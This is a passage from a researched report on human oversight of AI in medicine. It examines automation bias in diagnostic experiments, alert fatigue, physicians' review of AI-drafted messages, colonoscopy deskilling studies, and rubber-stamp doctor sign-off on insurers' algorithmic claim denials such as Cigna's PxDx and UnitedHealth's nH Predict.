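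Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such changes because they can track a tool's results across many patients. The experiment supports this conclusion, but it had weaknesses. The blocks always came in the same order, the task was a small part of a real examination, and 22 participants reported no professional experience.

### Whether experience protects

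The results on experience seem to conflict. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones. But in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians with over ten years' experience were more vulnerable to wrong advice than younger physicians, according to the Italian news agency LaPresse.

The mammography finding deserves more weight than the one LaPresse reported. The mammography result is based on only five very experienced radiologists, but the effect was large and other imaging studies found something similar. LaPresse's report relies on Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda, who wrote a letter about the trial, and it gives no figures for the older physicians. Only 22 people in the trial received altered advice, so splitting them by experience would leave small groups in which a few bad answers could reverse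 the result.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar study, in which readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers had rated such scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but did so in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

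Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that wrong AI advice misled less experienced readers more, even when they were only a few years behind in training. Twenty radiology residents read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the ten early-stage residents chose the right management in 45% of cases instead of 77%. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 89% instead of 91%. In cases of cancer, a falsely low estimate cut the early-stage residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%.

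The errors in that study were obvious, since each false estimate differed from the true one by at least 33 percentage points. Advanced residents gave the false estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, so they evidently recognised the errors, but subtler ones might have misled them too.

Skill at the particular task seems to protect doctors from wrong advice. Someone who has read thousands of mammograms can compare the AI's suggestion with her own strong impression of the image. Years in practice help less when the cases range across medicine, as they often do in vignettes, because an experienced surgeon may know less about a rare blood disorder than a recent graduate. This could reconcile the two findings, although nobody has tested it directly. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to their results, but their study included only 11 experienced doctors.

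The mammography results also show why a hospital might overestimate its junior staff. The three groups were almost equally accurate, at 80% to 82%, when the AI's suggestions were correct, and differences in skill appeared only when it was wrong. A hospital that measured accuracy while the tool was working well would therefore see no reason to prefer an experienced reviewer.

More sceptical doctors aren't necessarily better at judging AI advice, however. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, when doctors disagreed with the AI, professors accepted its diagnosis in 66% of cases and junior residents in 80%. When the professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. The AI in that study was usually right, so most of its advice deserved to be accepted.

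#### Whether AI training can backfire

Branda goes further, telling LaPresse that AI courses can leave doctors more exposed because feeling competent makes them less careful. That is plausible, but the trial by Qazi and colleagues doesn't provide evidence for it, because it included no untrained physicians for comparison. Testing the claim would require randomly assigning physicians to take the course or not, then giving both groups the same mix of right and wrong advice. If all the advice were wrong, a course that taught physicians to reject everything would look like a success.

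### Rare errors and real patients

Researchers plant many errors in the AI advice so that they have enough to measure. Real tools are usually wrong much less often, as a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology shows.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, after the training set | 12 of 40 suggestions (30%) |
| Qazi and colleagues, altered group | 3 of 6 cases (50%) |
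| Schlicker and colleagues | 20 of 40 recordings (50%) |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) | 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%) |

The fall in overall accuracy in these experiments therefore can't carry over to practice, but the share of wrong advice that doctors accept might. If inexperienced radiologists corrected 20% of a real tool's errors, as they did in the experiment, a tool that misread 300 of 1,000 mammograms would leave 240 errors uncorrected, while one that misread 23 would leave about 18.

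The pathology trial had no planted errors, and its results were much more favourable. With the AI's help, pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 readings and lost accuracy in 32. The researchers found only 12 readings in which adopting the AI's mistake had made a pathologist's diagnosis worse. That is 10% of the 120 readings in which the AI was wrong, though the pathologists would probably have got some of the 120 wrong without it. The ear study also had many more gains than losses, with 384 errors corrected and 46 correct diagnoses lost.

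These trials show that doctors using an accurate tool can do better overall, but not that they are good at catching its errors, because an accurate tool makes few. The 12 harmful readings came from a tool that was right 97.7% of the time, and the pathologists would have faced far more wrong advice if its accuracy had dropped.

Doctors could also accept wrong advice more or less often in a clinic than in an experiment. Participants who see an obvious error every few cases may become suspicious and start checking everything, while a doctor whose tool has been right for months has less reason to check. Experiments with many errors may therefore make reviewers look more alert than they are. However, nobody in these experiments could hurt a patient or be sued, so a doctor may read a real patient's mammogram more carefully than a volunteer would.

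Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Researchers can plant a wrong answer in an easy case, where a competent doctor should catch it. Real tools tend to fail on cases that doctors find hard too, as the bowel-endoscopy study showed, so the doctor may not have a better answer. But a planted error may be more convincing than a real one if researchers designed it to be subtle.

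Cusacovich and colleagues note that most randomised evidence on diagnostic help from language models comes from written vignettes or structured tasks. A doctor working from a vignette can't check the AI's advice by examining the patient again, ordering a test or asking a colleague. A real patient might also mention something that contradicts the AI, if the doctor has time to listen.

The participants weren't rushed. Qazi and colleagues allowed more than 12 minutes per case. In the heart-sound experiment, participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and take a break halfway through, but most still didn't notice that the AI had failed.

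## Workload and loss of skill

A family doctor has far less time for each decision than the volunteers in those experiments had. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that a primary care physician typically handles about 150 inbox messages a day. This takes an hour and a half, or 36 seconds per message, and often runs past clinic hours. At that pace, even a knowledgeable doctor who intends to check everything may not manage to. Working with AI every day may also change how hard she looks for errors, and perhaps how well she can find them.

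### Alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have decades of experience with drug alerts, a kind of automated advice that interrupts a doctor's prescription to warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or a wrong dose. In a review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Langlotz's estimate of about half is at the low end of that range.

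Doctors can be right to override a warning, for example when the patient has taken the drug for years without a reaction, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that they are ignoring good advice. An override is a mistake if the warning applied and the doctor should have changed the order. To tell the two apart, researchers have pharmacists or physicians review patients' records and judge each override against agreed criteria. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across studies.

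One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered several types of alert in outpatient care. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Mistaken overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

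Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but nearly all the allergy overrides were justified and most of the kidney overrides were mistakes. A hospital that tracked only the override rate would miss this difference. It should fix the allergy alerts and find out why doctors dismiss kidney alerts that apply to their patients.

These judgements are less certain than the percentages suggest. Two of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts were that the patient had tolerated the drug before and that they would monitor the patient. A reviewer can check the first in the record, but the second is a plan that protects the patient only if someone later does the blood test. The typical doctor also probably did better than the 29% at the bottom of the range, which comes from a study of kidney-related alerts. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts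 about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* appears to be that study, and it drew 200 of its 300 overrides from the most frequent overriders.

Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs after such overrides, and all five reported an increase.

#### How false alarms teach dismissal

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many that don't matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* describes a system that raised 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders in under a year. Reviewers examined 382 of the alerts and found 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, expecting those alerts to be less relevant, so the share among all alerts was probably higher.

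When 7.3% of alerts are correct, a doctor sees about 14 for each one worth reading. If looking into an alert takes 30 seconds, she spends seven minutes per useful warning. If she dismisses them all unread, she saves that time and is right 13 times out of 14. The wrong dismissal usually feels no different from the others, because the true alert looks like the false ones and the patient falls ill days later or, with luck, not at all. So her daily experience rewards dismissing alerts unread.

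Poly and colleagues list frequent irrelevant alerts among the main causes of mistaken overrides, along with poorly designed systems and doctors' errors of judgement. Most of this evidence concerns alerts that follow fixed rules, but machine learning doesn't remove the problem. Both versions of Epic's sepsis model also raised false alarms.

### Watching for rare errors

A very accurate tool creates a different problem, because nearly everything the reviewer checks is right. In their *JAMA* commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that hospitals rely too heavily on human vigilance, which is unreliable, to keep the use of AI safe. They want AI tools designed to support clinicians' vigilance instead of assuming it.

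It is hard to stay watchful when a tool is rarely wrong. Suppose a tool makes an error in one of every 100 outputs and a doctor reviews 40 outputs a day. She meets an error about every two and a half days, and her checks in between only confirm that the outputs were right. If she catches 30% of the errors, she notices one about every eight working days. Since nobody tells her about the rest, the tool seems to her to be right 99.7% of the time. Missing more errors would make it look even more reliable, so she would see less reason to check it.

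Some experimental evidence suggests that people look less carefully when they expect a machine to help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two such experiments. In one, doctors' eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when AI was marking polyps. In the other, readers of mammograms became significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. Both were early laboratory studies, and neither followed patients.

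### Checking what AI has drafted

A doctor can accept or dismiss an alert with a click, but a drafted letter or note takes longer to review because she has to read it, compare it with the record and check for omissions.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area would remove errors from AI-drafted replies to patients before "sending" them. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors.

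For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction, epocrates reports, so *d* in the error formula was between 25% and 35%. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that drafts reduced their mental workload.

These figures also show that editing a draft is different from checking it. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would overestimate how well its reviewers check them. The study was a small simulation, though, and four errors are too few to show which kinds physicians tend to miss.

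Physicians can't detect some errors by reading the draft alone. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tse and colleagues of messages sent through the accounts of 12- to 17-year-olds, some of which were written by a parent. When someone other than the patient had written the message, GPT-4 recognised this 76% of the time. In the remaining cases, a well-written reply meant for a teenager could go to her mother, although GPT-4 disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases. To catch the mistake, the physician has to reread the original message and check who wrote it.

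How well a reply is written is also no guide to its accuracy. In another study in the same review, health professionals rated GPT's replies as more readable and more empathetic than doctors' replies, but no more or less accurate.

Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-generated replies with those physicians had written in 146,000 conversations with more than 10,000 patients. The AI replies were often too long, omitted follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the researchers concluded drafts may sometimes add editing work. They inferred this from differences between the texts and didn't observe anyone editing.

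This seems to contradict the physicians in the Biro simulation, who found that drafts lightened their load. But both could be right, because a draft that needs many corrections still saves effort if the physician doesn't make them.

Visit notes are harder to check than replies, because the physician has to compare the note with a conversation that may have ended six patients ago. If a patient mentioned chest pain on his way out and the note reads "no chest pain", nothing on the page looks wrong. Physicians probably miss many such errors, given the factual error rates Wang and colleagues found in clinicians' AI-assisted documentation.

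#### The hours a proper check takes

Suppose a family doctor sees 20 patients a day, and AI drafts a note for each visit and a reply to each of the 20 inbox messages that need one. Assume she needs two minutes to check a reply properly, which means reading the message and the draft, confirming the drugs and test results in the record, and fixing any mistakes. Checking a note takes three minutes because she also has to recall the visit. She would need three minutes to write a reply herself and six to write a note, but only 30 seconds to skim either draft. These figures are assumptions, though 30 seconds is close to the 36 seconds physicians now spend on an average inbox message.

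| | Doctor writes it | Doctor checks the draft properly | Doctor skims the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 replies | 60 min | 40 min | 10 min |
| 20 visit notes | 120 min | 60 min | 10 min |
| Total | 180 min | 100 min | 20 min |

Checking the drafts properly takes 100 minutes a day, 80 minutes less than writing everything, so the drafts are useful even to a careful doctor. Skimming them saves 160 minutes, but half of that apparent saving comes from not checking properly. If the clinic fills those 160 minutes with extra appointments, its doctors won't have time to check properly even if they want to.

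Checking also finds fewer errors per hour as the drafts improve. If one draft in 20 contains an error that matters, there are two such errors a day. Checking properly takes 80 minutes a day more than skimming, or 40 minutes per error, assuming that she finds both and would have missed both by skimming. If only one draft in 100 contains such an error, finding each one takes 200 extra minutes. Few managers would pay for that much time, although each remaining error can harm a patient just as badly. The same problem applies to reviewers of insurance claims, who may have even less time per case.

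### The Polish colonoscopy study

Lack of time on its own weakens a doctor's review, and so would deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after regular reliance on a tool.

Budzyń and colleagues looked for loss of skill among doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for almost 28 years on average.

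Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The second group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but its patients were slightly younger. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second group.

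The fall was in the surrogate outcome. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same, at about 0.06, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers were so few that the study could easily have missed a real change, but there was no sign that doctors began overlooking the most dangerous growths.

#### Did AI cause the fall?

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests workload as an explanation. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors miss more.

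Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise to Poland suspending its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so many of the extra ones may have filled slots that screening used to take. The doctors' total workload therefore probably rose by less than Osmani's figures suggest. But the explanation also strengthens a different objection, because patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find.

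Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patients probably remained after adjustment. She also notes that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. Without those data, there is no way to tell whether the doctors had lost skill or simply hurried.

The results on days with AI also fit poorly with the deskilling explanation. With the tool's help, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that trials may exaggerate AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom AI has already made worse. But if lost skill were the only cause of the decline, one would expect the tool to make up for it. A change in patients or pace would have lowered detection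 on days with and without AI.

A few doctors also account for much of the fall. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group of 19, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change that could be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the counts, the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, though they did just over a quarter of the procedures. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

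Budzyń and colleagues argue that a general change over time is unlikely because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly shift in a few months. The same reasoning makes it hard to see how AI could have eroded those skills in three months. A change in effort is easier to believe, and the researchers themselves propose that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

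In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the effect "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths may focus instead on exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. The study can't show where the doctors' attention went, and patients examined on days without AI would have gained little from such a shift. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, and called for better trials.

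### Studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial reported in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the two studies don't come from opposing research groups.

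| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval rules out a lasting fall as large as the Polish one, at least on this measure.

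The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a temporary loss of skill. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it and had time to recover their habits. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the tool is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The trial didn't count polyps under 5 mm, which doctors may stop noticing first. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

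Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years as they worked both with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), reports that detection without AI didn't decline, and that doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved. The research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

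Learning with AI from the start doesn't seem to do obvious damage either. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors, so one talented trainee could have changed the result.

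Sánchez reviewed the research in October 2026 and found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Lasting loss of skill after a few months of AI therefore looks unlikely, at least in colonoscopy. A drop in attention on days when the tool is off is more plausible, and it has the same effect on the patient. None of these studies covers doctors who have used AI for every case for ten years.

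### How reliance feeds itself

Scientific American's *Early results are in* reported in 2026 on a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills. Robert Wachter, who co-wrote the commentary on vigilance, asks whether that loss would matter. He told Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, that new technology has often made old skills obsolete without harm. Few doctors today could examine a heart and lungs as their predecessors did before the stethoscope.

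The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad answers in the same article that AI is different because models drift and therefore need long-term human supervision. A doctor who supervises a polyp detector needs to be able to find polyps, whereas doctors could check a stethoscope without the skill it replaced.

Here is an invented example of what happens when that ability weakens. Suppose a practised doctor finds 80% of polyps on her own and an out-of-practice one finds 60%, and that each does equally well on the polyps the AI misses. Of every 100 polyps, doctor and AI together miss:

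| | Practised doctor | Out-of-practice doctor |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds 90 of 100 | 2 | 4 |
| AI finds 70 of 100 | 6 | 12 |
| AI is switched off | 20 | 40 |

While the AI works well, the loss of skill lowers the team's detection rate only from 98% to 96%, which a hospital would hardly notice. The damage becomes obvious when the AI deteriorates or breaks down, and by then the hospital has lost much of its protection.

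Relying on the tool makes the doctor faster, and the clinic gives her more patients, so she has fewer chances to work out a case herself. As she gets less practice, or just less used to searching, she becomes worse at telling when the tool is wrong. Deferring to it then seems more sensible to her, which saves more time and continues the cycle. She may lose confidence before she loses ability, as happened in the heart-sound experiment.

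Physicians clearly let errors through in drafts that save them effort, but the evidence that they lose skill is weaker. Only the Polish study suggests that AI made experienced doctors worse at working without it. If Pedersen and colleagues are right that such a loss fades, a hospital could break the cycle by having doctors regularly work without AI, though this would use up some of the time the tool had saved.

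## Human sign-off on insurance denials

Health insurers also have doctors approve software's recommendations, which are often to deny payment. The reviewing doctor works for the insurer, has never met the patient, and may have far less than 30 seconds for each case.

### Where the doctor signs

A US insurer can refuse to pay at two points. With prior authorisation, the patient's doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. With an ordinary claim, the insurer decides whether to pay the bill after the patient has had the treatment. At either point, the insurer may refuse because it considers the treatment not medically necessary.

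Many states require one of the insurer's own doctors, called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. In the usual process, according to ProPublica, a nurse screens the claim, then a medical director examines the patient's records and the coverage policy before deciding. Processing one denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars.

Insurers can use software to approve requests automatically, to pick out claims for denial, or to forecast how much care a patient will need. Rules on human review mostly concern denials, which makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

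### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is the insurer Cigna's list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each diagnosis. Software compares each claim with the list and marks mismatches for denial. It applies a fixed rule rather than machine learning, so PxDx isn't clinical AI in the strict sense. But doctors sign off on its denials just as they do with AI, and PxDx is the best-documented case of how little review that sign-off can involve.

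According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, which is more than 70 doctors could do working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would be inefficient and require hiring many more medical directors.

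When doctors sign every denial without opening the file, this is nominal oversight. They can't correct mistakes that only the file would reveal. In the error formula, *d* and *f* are both close to zero, so the final decisions are almost exactly the software's.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

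Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and it denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said PxDx never prevents anyone from getting care, because the review happens after treatment.

Even if PxDx only sorts claims, as this account holds, someone still has to check the ones it rejects. A 2014 Cigna presentation shows that the company expected PxDx to reduce payments as well as speed them up. At the time, Cigna paid for a certain nerve test without reviewing any claims. It added the test to the PxDx list after estimating that doing so would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

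None of this shows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Muney says the list targeted care that Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful, and some of the claims probably deserved refusal. The dispute is now in a federal court in California, where patients asked in October 2026 to sue as a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

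### nH Predict and the UnitedHealth lawsuit

Medicare is the US government's insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Many of them get it through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. UnitedHealth, one of the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay. NaviHealth's nH Predict tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains.

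The lawsuit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. His plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the algorithm override doctors' judgement. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded.

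UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed in September 2026, that one of its plans covered Lokken and didn't pay for his care after the denial. It denies every allegation it doesn't expressly admit. InsuranceNewsNet reports in *Minnesota judge* that UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as a guide.

The news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, which is about five hours for a 20-day forecast. If managers applied the goal to each patient, staff would have had almost no room to disagree with the forecast, whatever their formal authority. Staff could still have extended one stay and shortened another if the goal applied to an average over many patients.

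No court has decided whether any of this is true. According to UnitedHealth's filing, the judge has dismissed most of the original legal claims and has not certified a class. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to give the plaintiffs internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, and the case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

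### What a high reversal rate shows

The 90% in the complaint covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it is not nH Predict's error rate, although social media posts have called it that. At the complaint's figures, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. No one reviews the other 9,980 again, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%.

The 0.2% appeal rate in the complaint may not describe nH Predict either. PBS gives the same rate for 49 million denials by US insurers in 2021, so the complaint's figure may be a general one.

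The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published better data in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The report is about requests in June 2024 to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The 19 insurers in the review covered about 86% of people in Medicare Advantage (PALTmed, 2026). They denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

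So of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed 180 and the insurers reversed 171. The overall error rate depends on the 820 that nobody appealed:

| Wrong denials among the 820 | Wrong denials in total | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 17% |
| One in five | 335 | 34% |
| All | 991 | 99% |

People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true figure well below 95%. But a frail patient who has just left hospital may give up on a strong case, so nobody can assume the unappealed denials were right. The table also counts every reversal as an error, but some patients may have won by sending documents the first reviewer didn't have.

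The appeal rate matters as much as the reversal rate. Healthcare Dive reports that patients appealed about a third of denials for long-term care hospitals, and insurers reversed 36% of the denials that were appealed. At least 12% of all denials for these hospitals were therefore wrong, which is not far below the 17% for nursing facilities, even though the reversal rates are very different.

The same arithmetic applies to PxDx. ProPublica reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna about a reversal rate of about 80% for denied prior authorisations. If that rate was typical, she wrote, it suggested that PxDx was leaving patients with bills their insurance should have covered. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 80% of those appeals succeeded, they would establish an error in 4% of denials.

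Even a minimum of 17% is a poor result for the human review of nursing-facility requests. Federal rules require a health professional to review such denials before insurers issue them. If the insurers followed the rules, a professional had approved each of the 171 denials they later reversed. HHS OIG concludes only that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care and that the unappealed denials are a concern.

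The insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials by naviHealth, which handled half of all the requests. This doesn't show that nH Predict was at fault, because the requests were about admission and the tool forecasts how long a patient needs care. The reversal rate for all insurers was also nearly as high.

### What the rules require of the reviewer

| | Signature | Independent judgement | Record of the review | Checks on compliance |
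|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Not added by this law | A licensed professional must decide | Disclosure rules, but no added record for each case | Provides for audits and compliance reviews |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Required by earlier law | Required explicitly | Not required by this law | None set out in this law |
| Medicare Advantage | Not in the reviewer rule | A qualified professional must review the denial | Not in the reviewer rule | Federal report on reversals, not on how reviewers worked |
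| Medicare's WISeR programme | Not among the required contents of a denial letter | A clinician must confirm the denial | The letter must explain the decision in detail | Audits, and warnings to four of six companies |

California's law took effect on 1 January 2025. Only a licensed physician or other health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). That person must also consider the patient's history and circumstances, so a doctor who approves the software's answer without opening the file would break the law. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* lists provisions for audits and compliance reviews, but these provisions don't show that reviewers are complying.

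Arizona's law is more explicit about how the reviewer should reach a decision. Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. An earlier version would have banned insurers from using AI to deny care, according to the Arizona House of Representatives, but the law as passed doesn't mention AI. Its wording therefore also covers recommendations from a list like PxDx or from a nurse.

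Signing a batch of 50 denials in ten seconds could hardly count as individual review. A medical director who glances at each file and follows the software is harder to catch, because the law sets no minimum time and doesn't require her to record what she checked. Arizona already required the medical director to sign written denials, and van Terheyden's case shows that a signature is weak evidence of review. A regulator could learn more from the time spent on each case, which Cigna already tracked, or from planting known errors among the denials to see whether reviewers catch them. The law has been in force only since July 2026.

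Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require the reviewer to have expertise suited to the treatment and the insurer to base its decision on the individual patient's circumstances. An algorithm's forecast based on six million other people can't meet the second requirement by itself. HHS OIG recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, regularly collect data on individual requests and find out what goes wrong in the first review. CMS did not clearly accept or reject the recommendations on nursing facilities.

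### WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026, CMS introduced it in six states for 13 kinds of treatment that the agency considers prone to fraud or waste, in a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR). The concern about waste has some basis. Medicare's spending on one of the treatments, skin substitutes, had risen by nearly 700% in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

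Six technology companies process the requests with AI. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every denial and confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. Cohere Health, which handles Texas requests, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. This division of work is sensible, but the clinician knows the software didn't approve the cases she sees. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that busy clinicians will defer to the software. The experiments on wrong advice make that plausible, though none tested insurance reviewers.

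The companies also earn a share of the money that denials save. They lose the payment if the patient wins an appeal, which is a weak deterrent if few patients appeal. CMS reduces payments for inaccurate or late decisions, but only by 5% to 10%, according to records that the EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the agency. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or remove a company from the programme.

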